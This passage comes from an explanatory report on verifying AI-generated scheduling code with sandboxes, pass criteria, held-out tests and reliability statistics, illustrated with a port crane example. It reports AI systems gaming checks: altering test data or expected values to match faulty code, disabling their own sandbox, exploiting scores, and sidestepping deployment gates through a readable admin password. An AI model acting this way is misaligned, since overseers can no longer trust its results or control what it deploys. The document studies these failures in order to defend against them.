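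- A scheduler meant to help devices with weak signals reduced the speed of one of them from 13.25 to 11.07 megabits per second, compared with a standard method. All three devices with good signals got faster.

Elkael and colleagues think the last of these faults comes from a feedback loop. The scheduler identifies weak devices by their recent speed, so a device with a good signal that has just had a slow spell counts as weak and gets extra capacity. That slows the others, which then count as weak too. Replay would miss this, because recorded speeds don't change when the scheduler does. The results come from five stationary modems in one building, mostly with the settings the papers suggested, so some of these methods may do better elsewhere or with tuning.

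A 140-minute test is too slow for an emergency, so ALLSTaR builds new schedulers from parts that have already passed testing. In one example, an operator asked for 80% of the capacity to go to devices with bursty traffic, with delays of at most 50 milliseconds if there were only one or two such devices. The model combined tested parts with a new rule, and the two bursty devices got 95% of their data within about 25 milliseconds, which met the target. For the other three devices, which shared the remaining 20% of the capacity, the equivalent figure was between 10.8 and 29 seconds. Only a test of the whole combination could reveal these longer delays.

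*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) does all the checking in advance. The Linux verifier checks a library of schedulers once, when the system loads it, and afterward the model can only choose a scheduler by number. Switching schedulers typically takes less than a millionth of a second, and in 60,217 trials an invalid number had no effect. A port could prepare functions for a broken crane in the same way, but this wouldn't help with an emergency nobody had prepared for.

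### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centers

Google's data centers use a scheduler called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, or the other way around, and the leftover capacity is then stranded. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the function that ranks machines for each job. It produced this formula:

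score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg favors the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free has *m* = 0.125 and scores about −4.9. Borg favors the first machine because the job would use equal shares of its free processors and memory, whereas the second would be left with 56 gigabytes free but only 2 processors.

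AlphaEvolve scored candidate functions in a simulator of the data centers, using historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning function on recent data that the search had not used, to guard against a function that does well only on the snapshots used to select it. The winning function beat the one then in use, and Google rolled it out to all its data centers. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results and showed that the function recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the function had been in production for over a year.

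Novikov and colleagues describe no shadow run or canary, but the function could do little harm. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and the new function only ranks those. A bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it. The function is also only a few lines long, so an engineer can read all of it. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred it to a trained neural policy partly because code is easier to understand and debug.

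A port could limit `assign_cranes` in a similar way. The model's function would propose cranes, and fixed code would check the proposal against every crane on the rail. That check would reject cranes 5, 6 and 3 no matter how the model had written the function.

AlphaEvolve has since become a commercial product. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, reports that customers supply a starting program and the method for scoring new ones. Google Cloud describes four steps: define the problem, set up the scoring, let AlphaEvolve optimize the code, and deploy the result directly into production. A customer who follows only those steps would skip the test on unseen data that Google ran for its own scheduler.

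### Keeping the author out of the test

A model that writes code needs feedback on whether the code passed and, ideally, why it failed. But if the model can also change the test, that may be the easiest way to pass, as with the altered due dates in Çetinkaya and colleagues' early trials. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will keep those that tamper with the test along with the good ones. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for restricting what agents' code may do, cites a case of self-improving agents disabling their own sandbox.

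At the port, a model with access to the simulator could delete crane 4 from the simulated rail. It might even do so only to make the simulator match its new list of working cranes. The faulty `assign_cranes` would then pass every simulated day without a collision.

To prevent this, the candidate should run under an account that can read its inputs and return its outputs but can't write to the simulator, the test cases or the scoring code. The score should come from the simulator's record of where the cranes went, since a candidate's own report could be wrong. AlphaEvolve uses markers in a program to show which blocks the model may rewrite, and in Novikov and colleagues' example the scoring function is outside those blocks. The markers don't restrict what the edited code can do when it runs, so the sandbox is still needed.

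Someone could also change the code after it passes the test but before it is installed. A signed token can let the live system reject any code that doesn't match what was tested, provided the signature covers the exact code that passed and only the testing system holds the signing key.

These stages don't protect the system if the model can bypass them. Zheng and colleagues say their agent can deploy schedulers without administrator rights, but under the setup instructions on the SchedCP page, the user stores the administrator password in a setting that programs started from the same session can normally read. An agent with that password could install a scheduler without a token.

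## What should count as passing?

Even if the model can't tamper with a trial, the trial only produces results, such as lists of cranes, waiting times and a log of collisions. The gate needs a pass criterion to turn them into a decision. A criterion can make four kinds of demand, and each one on its own lets some bad code through:

| The candidate must | At the port | Bad code that can still pass |
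|---|---|---|
| Run without an error | Return a list of cranes or `WAIT` within a second | The faulty `assign_cranes` |
| Break no hard constraint | Never send a crane past another crane | A function that always returns `WAIT` |
| Do at least as well as the function it replaces | Keep the average wait no longer than before | A slightly better version of a terrible function |
| Meet a target | Keep the average wait under eight hours | A function that serves most ships quickly and leaves one waiting for days |

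A hard constraint is a condition that every decision must satisfy, however good its other results are. *Constraint and Mathematical Programming Models for Integrated Port Container Terminal Operations* (2017) treats productivity as the goal, but allows only schedules in which cranes keep a safe distance and never cross. If the safety distance is δ bays (a bay is a slice across the ship), cranes *v* and *w* must stay at least (δ + 1) × |*v* − *w*| bays apart. With δ = 1, cranes 3 and 5 must be at least four bays apart, which leaves room for crane 4 and a gap on each side of it.

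That rule assumes crane 4 can still move, so after a breakdown someone has to check that the constraints still describe the quay.

Comparing the new function with the old one is convenient because nobody has to decide what a good result would be. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the instructions of AI agents and keeps a change only if the pass rate on its test cases is at least as high as before. But a change can fix one case and break another without lowering the pass rate, and at a port the new failure could cause a collision.

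### Why a single score is unsafe

Avoiding collisions should be a constraint, so that a candidate that causes one fails no matter how much time it saves. A penalty in a total score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a port scores a month's trial as the total hours that ships wait plus 500 for each collision, and the lowest score wins. A candidate that saves 600 hours and causes one collision then beats a safe one by 100 points. Raising the penalty to 5,000 doesn't solve the problem, because a candidate that causes one collision still wins if it saves 5,100 hours.

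*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes using language models to search for better code on ten computer-systems problems. One task was to spread a large AI model's parts, called experts, evenly across processors. A program got a high score for balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, so the researchers had to add a rule that every expert gets at least one copy. Another program, for sending data between clouds, cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

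The same researchers also struggled to choose weights in the balancing task, where they gave equal weight to balance and to the speed of the program. They avoided this difficulty in a task about running jobs on cheap cloud machines that can disappear at any time. A program was valid only if every job met its deadline, and they compared costs only among valid programs. The best valid program improved cost savings by 6% on average over the best published policy.

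A score can also improve because the measurement has broken. In an early version of Wahi's system, one model rated code from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned text with no ratings in it, and the test program silently filled in a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder. A rule that every answer must contain a rating would have prevented this.

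Scores are still useful during a search. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends giving invalid programs a low score instead of discarding them, since a later attempt may reuse their good parts. The search can rank its attempts by score as long as the gate applies the constraints separately.

### Where the oracle comes from

Every criterion depends on an oracle, a means of deciding whether an observed result is right. The simulator's record of crane positions is enough to detect a collision. It is harder to judge whether 5, 6 and 3 is the right answer for a given ship. The oracle for that might be a written specification, an older program, a second program or an experienced dispatcher.

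The easiest option is to have the model that wrote the code write the tests too. Sion and April (2026) explain in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that the model then bases both the code and the tests on one interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the tests share the code's error and don't catch it. The faulty `assign_cranes` treats a failed crane as if it were no longer on the quay. Tests based on the same assumption would check that no ship gets crane 4 and that the working cranes don't cross one another, and the function would pass.

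Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, looked for this problem in AI agents that wrote engineering calculations and could test their code before submitting it. The agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 were wrong. In 28.5% of the wrong programs, the agent's tests shared an error with its code. In 12% of them, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code. One agent replaced a correct expected stress value with one that matched its incorrect output. Language models did most of this classification, so the percentages are approximate.

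Poor coverage was more common. The tests left out relevant cases in 73.1% of the wrong programs, so an independent tester helps only if it also tests more cases. Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 test it from the specification, without seeing the source. They estimated an 88.8% chance that the pair would succeed on three attempts in a row, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote the code alone in a single pass. Some of that gain may come from the extra chances to revise.

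The tester may not need to be a different model. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. Tests from a model that started with a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. A model from another provider did no better. A few of the independent tests expected the wrong answer, so they could reject sound code.

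Tests based on existing code carry a different risk because they can record its faults as expected behavior. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. At the port, a test written from the faulty `assign_cranes` might record 5, 6 and 3 as the expected answer for the big ship, and it would then reject the correct repair.

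It is better to show the model the requirement and not the code. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, found that expected results written this way agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program, though accuracy varied a lot between models and between bugs. Models are also better at thinking of situations to test than at working out the right answers. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests from a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, on seven benchmarks. On each one, about 80% or more of the errors were in the expected output, and the rest were in the input. A port could therefore have a model invent awkward arrangements of ships and cranes, and get the right answers from another source.

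A second program, written separately from the same specification, can supply those answers, and any disagreement between the two is worth investigating. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traced most of the errors in such programs to weaknesses in the specification. If the specification leaves out the fact that a broken crane stays on the rail, both programs may fail to account for it.

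A model can still help judge things that are hard to calculate, such as whether a dispatcher could understand the new code. Under Wahi's rule, a rejection by a mechanical check overrides a model's approval.

### MorphSched's criterion

In MorphSched, the system Zhang describes, a language model writes a complete Linux scheduler for one foreground program, such as a database, that competes with a background program for the processors. A model told only to speed up the database could easily do so by starving everything else of processor time. Zhang designed the pass criterion to rule this out.

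MorphSched first runs both programs under EEVDF, Linux's default scheduler, to get a baseline. It records the foreground program's p99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, and the throughput of both programs, meaning how much work they complete per second. The target for a new scheduler is a fraction α of the baseline latency:

target = α × *L*₀

Zhang prefers this to a fixed target such as 5 milliseconds, because a slow or busy machine might never meet that target. The model would then keep rewriting code that had nothing wrong with it.

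The background program must also keep at least a fraction ρ of its baseline throughput. MorphSched calculates how far a candidate falls short of each requirement:

foreground violation *V*₁ = max(0, (*L* − target) / target)

background violation *V*₂ = max(0, (ρ*B*₀ − *B*) / *B*₀)

Here *L* is the candidate's p99 latency, *B* is the background throughput under the candidate, and *B*₀ is its value under EEVDF. If the foreground program is meant to maximize throughput, a shortfall in its throughput replaces the latency violation. The gate accepts a candidate only if *V*₁ and *V*₂ are both zero.

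Suppose the baseline latency is 10 ms, α is 0.8 and ρ is 0.85. The target is then 8 ms, and three candidates might do as follows:

| Latency | Background throughput kept | *V*₁ | *V*₂ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ms | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | Refuse |
| 7.9 ms | 88% | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| 8.4 ms | 95% | 0.05 | 0 | Refuse |

The first candidate is the fastest, but the gate refuses it because it takes too much from the background program.

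MorphSched also needs to know which failed attempts are worth building on, so it gives each candidate a score, where lower is better:

*J* = λ₁*V*₁ + λ₂*V*₂ − λ₃(*F*/*F*₀ + η*B*/*B*₀)

*F* and *F*₀ are the foreground throughput under the candidate and under EEVDF, and η sets how much background throughput counts. Zhang makes λ₁ and λ₂ much larger than λ₃ to keep extra throughput from making up for a violation, though it could still make up for a very small one. For example, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 100 and λ₃ = η = 1, a candidate that keeps 84.9% of background throughput has a violation of 0.001, which adds 0.1 to its score, while a 20% gain in foreground throughput subtracts 0.2. The candidate would still fail the separate acceptance rule.

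### MorphSched's results

Zhang tested MorphSched on five machines with four foreground programs, each running alone or beside one of five background programs. The new schedulers improved the main foreground measure in all 120 configurations, by 26.5% on average. Each result is the mean of only three runs, so some of the smaller gains could be noise.

For a selection of cases, Zhang also reports how each round of generation ended:

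| Outcome | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Failed to compile or to pass the kernel's verifier | 12 |
| Missed the performance requirements | 33 |
| Accepted | 24 |
| Total | 69 |

Of the 57 schedulers that compiled and passed the verifier, 33 didn't meet the criterion. A test that required only valid code could have accepted all 57.

In one accepted design, the foreground program was the database Redis and the background program kept the processors busy. The scheduler gave Redis a brief boost whenever it woke up and held back the background program only while Redis had recently been active. The p99 latency fell from 14.09 to 10.88 ms, and the background program kept 89.2% of its throughput, above the required 85%.

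This is good evidence that a model can meet both requirements, but weaker evidence that the background requirement was necessary. Zhang doesn't report a search without that requirement, so the results don't show how often the model would have starved the background program. The published figures for background throughput also cover only one of the five background programs.

The criterion didn't cover average latency. Zhang lists average latency for 90 configurations, and it rose in nine of them, by up to 8.7%, even though p99 latency improved in all 90. A scheduler can speed up the slowest 1% of requests while slowing down typical ones, so an operator who cares about both would have to include both in the criterion.

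When no candidate met the criterion, Zhang used the one with the lowest score, but doesn't report how many of the 120 results come from such candidates. Using them is reasonable in an experiment to find out how good the schedulers can get. In a live library, it would defeat the purpose of the gate by admitting a function that had failed the test, so the old function should stay in service.

### A criterion for `assign_cranes`

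The port could use the same structure for any revision of `assign_cranes` that follows a crane breakdown. Every call in every trial would have to satisfy these constraints:

1. The function returns `WAIT` or the required number of different cranes, within one second.
2. None of those cranes is busy or failed.
3. None of them has to pass another crane on the rail, whether that crane is working, idle or failed, unless the other crane is going to the same ship.
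4. The function returns `WAIT` only if no set of cranes satisfies the first three constraints.
5. When no crane has failed, the function gives the same answer as the old version.

The candidate would also have to meet two performance requirements in a simulation with the broken crane on the rail:

6. Ships spend no longer in port, on average, than they would if dispatchers assigned the cranes by hand using their usual rule for a breakdown.
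7. No ship waits more than six hours longer than it would under that rule.

The faulty revision fails constraint 3 as soon as the trial includes a big ship at the right end of the quay. A function that stays safe by never assigning anything fails constraint 4. A short checking program can act as the oracle for the first four constraints, because six cranes form only 63 possible sets and the program can try them all. An engineer should write this program from the rules of the rail, without looking at the candidate. The old function is the oracle for constraint 5, and it is reliable as long as every crane works.

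Waiting times from before the breakdown are too strict a baseline for requirement 6, since only five cranes still work. The old function is a poor baseline too. It would assign cranes 4, 5 and 6 to the big ship even though crane 4 is dead, so the ship would start at once with two working cranes and finish in 18 hours. The correct repair returns `WAIT` until somebody lowers the ship's requirement to two cranes. If the simulation leaves that step out, the old function will appear better than the correct repair. The simulation could lower the requirement automatically after, say, 30 minutes.

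Requirement 7 serves the same purpose as MorphSched's background requirement. Without it, a function could shorten the average by making one ship that is hard to schedule wait for days. The six-hour figure is invented, and a real terminal would choose its own.

Sion and April propose putting such a list in a "Verification Contract", which a person approves before any code exists, so the builder can't adjust the requirements to suit the code. The contract also lists questions the specification leaves open, such as whether a ship that needs three cranes may start with two. After the trial, a person gets a separate result for each requirement and a note of anything untested. Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because there is no evidence on how to combine such different results into one number.

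### Strict or lenient in an emergency

An emergency makes false rejections more harmful, which is a reason to relax the criterion, but how far to relax it depends on the fault. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as a false rejection on a normal day, and a slow schedule is twice as harmful. Weighing the two errors as before gives these limits:

| Fault | Highest acceptable probability, normal day | When false rejection is ten times as harmful |
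|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.1% | 1% |
| Slow schedule | 33% | 83% |

In the emergency, the port can accept a repair that will probably produce a poor schedule, but it still needs to be about 99% sure that the repair won't cause a collision. It should therefore keep all five constraints and relax only requirements 6 and 7.

This also suits the time available, because a computer can check the constraints on thousands of made-up quays in seconds or minutes. The long simulations mostly measure performance, and the port can shorten them or finish them after the repair is in use.

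A relative target like MorphSched's adjusts to an emergency automatically, provided the port measures the baseline under the same conditions. But a terrible baseline is easy to beat. If the average wait has risen to 19 hours, a 20% improvement still leaves it above 15. A fixed limit of, say, ten hours would be useful as a signal to call a manager, but missing it would be a poor reason to reject the repair, since it may be impossible for any software to meet that limit with five cranes.

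The port should choose its emergency thresholds in advance, because people with ships waiting will be tempted to drop whichever test is holding them up. A policy template from Purdue cyberTAP requires organizations to justify, test and review changes to their systems, explicitly including emergency changes.

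## How many trial runs are enough?

If a revised `assign_cranes` meets all five constraints in every call of a trial, the value of that result depends on how many calls there were and how the port chose them.

### No failures in *n* runs

Say a function fails on a fraction *p* of its calls, and each run of the trial is an independent call of the kind it will get in live use. It then gets through one run with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* runs without a failure, a tester can work out how high *p* would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

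(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of *p* is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Runs, none failed | 95% upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 199 | 1.49% | 1.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |

A function that fails on one call in four can therefore still pass ten runs in a row. If the faulty `assign_cranes` goes wrong for one ship in 1,000, a trial with 199 random ships has an 82% chance of missing the fault, and one with 1,000 ships still has a 37% chance.

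In classical statistics, the limit means only that software with a higher *p* would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains. It does not mean that *p* is below the limit with 95% probability. A probability for *p* also depends on what the tester believed before the trial.

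The count of trial runs applies to one version of the code. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out that after any change the tester has to start again from zero, unless there is a good reason to think the earlier runs still apply. If a candidate fails on run 900 and the model repairs it, the repaired version has no clean runs yet.

When a trial has some failures, a similar calculation gives a range. These are exact 95% intervals for MAFIG, the system that rewrites its own scheduling functions:

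| Setting | Failures | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 3 of 199 | 98.49% | 95.7% to 99.7% |
| Warehouse | 20 of 398 | 94.97% | 92.3% to 96.9% |
| Flight deck | 16 of 642 | 97.50% | 96.0% to 98.6% |

The port and deck intervals overlap, so the results don't show that MAFIG is more reliable at the port. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals indicate, because Zhao and colleagues drew the 199 port emergencies from only five categories, and a weakness in one category could affect many emergencies. The rates measure how often MAFIG successfully handles a new emergency, not how often any single function fails once it is in the library.

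### When the trial differs from live use

The formula works only if the port draws its trial conditions from the same mix it will face in live operation. If the trials use ships from a winter month when no big ships called, even 10,000 clean runs provide no evidence about how the code will handle big ships in summer.

Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Just before the failure, the formula would put its failure rate below one in 11,700 hours. In another example, a program counts its own calls and goes wrong when the counter passes 65,535. A port could test such a program with a million calls and never see the fault if it restarted the program for each simulated day.

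Runs can also depend on one another. Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure makes another more likely on the next run. Suppose a function fails on 1% of runs overall, but has a 90% chance of failing on the run after a failure. If runs were independent, the function would get through 299 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. In their model it does so 73% of the time, because failures come in streaks of about ten, with long gaps between them.

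Ships in the same simulated week face the same broken cranes and queue, so their results are likely to be related. If a trial covers 20 weeks with 50 ships each, counting 20 runs is safer than counting 1,000.

### The targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as the interlock that stops crane 3 before it hits crane 4. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the type of target depends on how often the function has to act. If it has to act less than once a year, the target is a probability of failure each time it is needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

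An annex to the standard gives the amount of failure-free use that would support each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its figures, which for 95% confidence are:

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million (about 340 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million (about 3,400 years) |
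| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million (about 34,000 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion (about 340,000 years) |

The figures again apply 3/*n* to the strict end of each range. The annex is advisory, and engineers disagree about it. The aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability, on the ground that their results don't deserve confidence. The annex dates from 2010, and voting on a revised version closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry for the next edition, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

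A scheduling function such as `assign_cranes` wouldn't normally have a SIL, because the interlock is there to prevent collisions. But a bad function can increase how often the interlock has to act. For a rarely used interlock, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the accident rate by multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand. Suppose the interlock fails once in 1,000 demands. If new scheduling code raises the demand rate from one every ten years to one a year, the expected collision rate rises from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000 years.

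### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone can't establish the lowest of these rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

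Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in a test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching the same target would take 1.3 years for a system that gets one input a day, and 16 days for one that gets one a month. They think few real-time systems qualify, partly because testers also need time to judge each answer. A function like `assign_cranes` comes close, since a port calls it only when a ship arrives and a short program can check the answer. At a tenth of a second per call, 300,000 calls take a little over eight hours. The same number of runs would take 208 days in a closed-loop simulation that needs a minute per run. A PLC that scans every ten milliseconds receives inputs too often for the exception to apply.

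*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, it has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A tester would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have a 50% chance that the program will run for another billion hours without failing.

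Testers usually have other evidence too, such as the record of earlier products from the same source, and Littlewood and Strigini consider how much it could add. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and there is no other evidence, they put the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes that is about 95%, which is useful but far from one failure in a billion. The record is also relevant only if the next product resembles the earlier ones. A language model can build up a record quickly because it writes so many functions, but a new model or a new kind of emergency makes the old record much less relevant.

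Mathematical proof is more powerful than trial runs because it can cover every input, including the ones nobody would have sampled. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof may contain mistakes and that the formal description it applies to may not match the real equipment. Computer proof checkers have largely dealt with the first objection. The second still matters at the port. A proof that no assigned crane ever has to pass another crane in the function's list would be correct for the faulty `assign_cranes`, because crane 4 is no longer in that list.

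A function this simple can be tested on every possible case instead of a sample. Each of the six cranes is idle, busy or failed, which gives 729 combinations. There are 64 possible arrangements of the cranes by side of the ship and order of distance from it, and the ship can need from one to six cranes. That makes 279,936 cases, and a computer can check them all against the rules of the rail. This leaves no sampling error, as long as the function keeps no information between calls. The test result can still be wrong about the real quay if, for example, a crane has failed and nobody has set its flag. Testing every case also becomes impractical for a function that plans a month of berths.

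A fourth reply is diversity, where several teams or models write the function separately and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each independently fail once in a million calls, two of them fail on the same call about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Daniels and Tudor, a later analysis of the same data found that a majority vote of three versions cut failures by a factor of five to nine. At the experiment's average failure rate of 0.07%, the vote would have cut failures by a factor of nearly 500 if they had been independent.

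Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence helps only modestly, and that designers should avoid needing extremely reliable software. They mention British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk has to come from separate protection. This is a reason to keep the port's collision interlock out of the model's reach.

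### How many candidates were sound to begin with

The share of faulty functions among those a gate admits depends on how many of the candidates are faulty, as well as on the gate. Suppose 60 of every 100 candidates are sound, and the gate admits all of these and 10% of the faulty ones. It admits 64 functions, of which four, or 6.25%, are faulty. If only 10 of the 100 are sound, the same gate admits 19, of which nine, or 47%, are faulty.

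The earlier limit, for a false acceptance 100 times as harmful as a false rejection, was that fewer than 1% of accepted functions may be faulty. To meet it, the gate can accept at most 1.5% of faulty candidates in the first case and 0.11% in the second. A port may therefore need a much stricter gate when it changes to a smaller, faster model or meets an emergency unlike any before.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming tasks. They took programs that had passed a basic set of tests and checked them against a much fuller set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong.

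An operator can't directly observe how many candidates are sound, but a change in the pass rate is a useful sign. In the example, the pass rate falls from 64% to 19%. The gate is working as intended, but each function that passes now deserves much less trust.

### Trying again after a rejection

Many systems let the model make another attempt when the gate rejects its code. Suppose an emergency is beyond the model's ability, so that everything it writes is faulty, and the gate admits 10% of faulty candidates. The gate rejects ten independent attempts in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With probability 65%, it admits something faulty. (The risk is lower if the model keeps making the same mistake, because a gate that catches it once will probably catch it again.)

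If the model solves 60 of 100 emergencies at the first attempt and can't solve the other 40, the gate admits four faulty functions, or 10% of the 40, when each emergency gets one attempt. With up to ten attempts, it admits about 26, which is 30% of all the functions it admits. To keep the chance of a false acceptance at 10% over ten attempts, the gate would have to admit only about 1% of faulty candidates at each attempt.

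Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect by generating 200 programs for each task. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones. When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they compared. When the harm was large enough relative to the benefit, it was best to make no attempts.

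Most systems also tell the model why its code failed, and this often helps. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models received error messages and details of failed tests on 32 hard problems, and all four solved substantially more than in a single attempt. But feedback also describes the test, and a model can fix the described case without fixing the underlying fault. If the model is told that crane 3 hit crane 4 when a ship at berth 5 needed three cranes, it might add a line that returns `WAIT` only in that situation. The new version would pass the test, but crane 2 would still hit crane 3 the next time crane 3 broke down.

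In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) tested how far such repairs can be trusted. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix 449 reported bugs in Python projects and required each fix to pass a test generated for that bug. They then used the projects' own tests, which the model never saw, to check whether the fix was right.

| Fixes that passed the generated test | Number | Wrong according to the hidden tests |
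|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| After feedback | 22 | 14 (64%) |

Feedback may not explain the whole difference, since the second group contains only bugs the model had already failed to fix, which are probably harder. Even when the model couldn't see the test and learned only whether it had passed, eight of the 14 fixes that passed were wrong. These numbers are small and the models are now old, but the risk isn't limited to weak models, because any process that keeps revising code until it passes a fixed test will favor code that suits that test.

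The remedy is to hold some conditions back. A port with 200 simulated days could use 150 for feedback and keep 50 for the final decision, without giving the model any details of those 50. A repair aimed at one berth would probably fail on those 50 days. Each time the port rejects a candidate on the held-out days and asks for another, it favors code that suits those days, so it should replace them periodically.

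The held-out days should also come from a source other than the model's prompt. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models falsely told that a list was already sorted wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the tests that could have exposed the mistake.

### Faults that build up

Even a good gate lets some faulty functions through, and they accumulate if functions are added to the library but never removed. If each admitted function has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that 100 of them include at least one faulty function is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each has a 6.25% chance, that figure rises to over 99%, and the library would contain about six faulty functions on average.

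Later tests may not find these faults. Charoosaei and colleagues put many faults into three Python projects at once and ran each project's own tests. The tests caught at least 14% to 30% of the faults and at most 34% to 57%, depending on the project. Generated tests that had recorded a fault as correct behavior still treated it as correct when a dozen other faults were present.

A function's trial runs also become weaker evidence when another function it calls is replaced. The berth function may have 10,000 clean runs, for example, but all with the old crane function. A port that adds a new function every week may never have a long record for the library as a whole, but it can at least rerun the trials of every function that depends on the one it has changed.

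### Choosing hard conditions on purpose

Random sampling is a slow way to find a rare fault. If `assign_cranes` goes wrong for one ship in 1,000, the port needs to test about 3,000 random ships for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, though an experienced tester could find it in minutes.

Such a tester would start with boundary values, the inputs at the edge of a rule, because programmers often get these slightly wrong. If two cranes can reach a ship, the tester tries ships that need two and three. The tester would also use fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures such as a stopped crane, a frozen sensor or a lost message. For example, the tester could break each of the six cranes in turn, place a ship beyond each end of the row and ask for every number of cranes from one to six, with all the other cranes idle. That makes only 72 cases, and the faulty `assign_cranes`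 sends a crane through a broken one in 30 of them.

A computer can also search for failures. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model that looks for valid inputs on which competing programs give different answers. In one case, this exposed an incorrect program that had passed all the standard tests for its problem. A port could similarly compare two candidate programs on thousands of made-up quays, or have the simulator keep adjusting a quay to bring the cranes closer together until they collide.

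Such tests don't estimate a failure rate. The faulty function fails in 42% of the 72 chosen cases but for only 0.1% of live ships. The tests can also understate the live failure rate. If a candidate passes all 72, the formula with *n* = 72 gives a limit of about 4%, but that limit doesn't apply to live use because the cases weren't drawn from live conditions. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing as more an aid to debugging than a way to measure dependability. The port could weight each case by how often it occurs, but it probably knows this least well for the rare cases that matter most.

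Testing needs both deliberately chosen cases and randomly sampled ones. The chosen cases should come first because they can reject bad programs in few runs. A random sample can then give an upper bound on the failure rate of any program that passes them.

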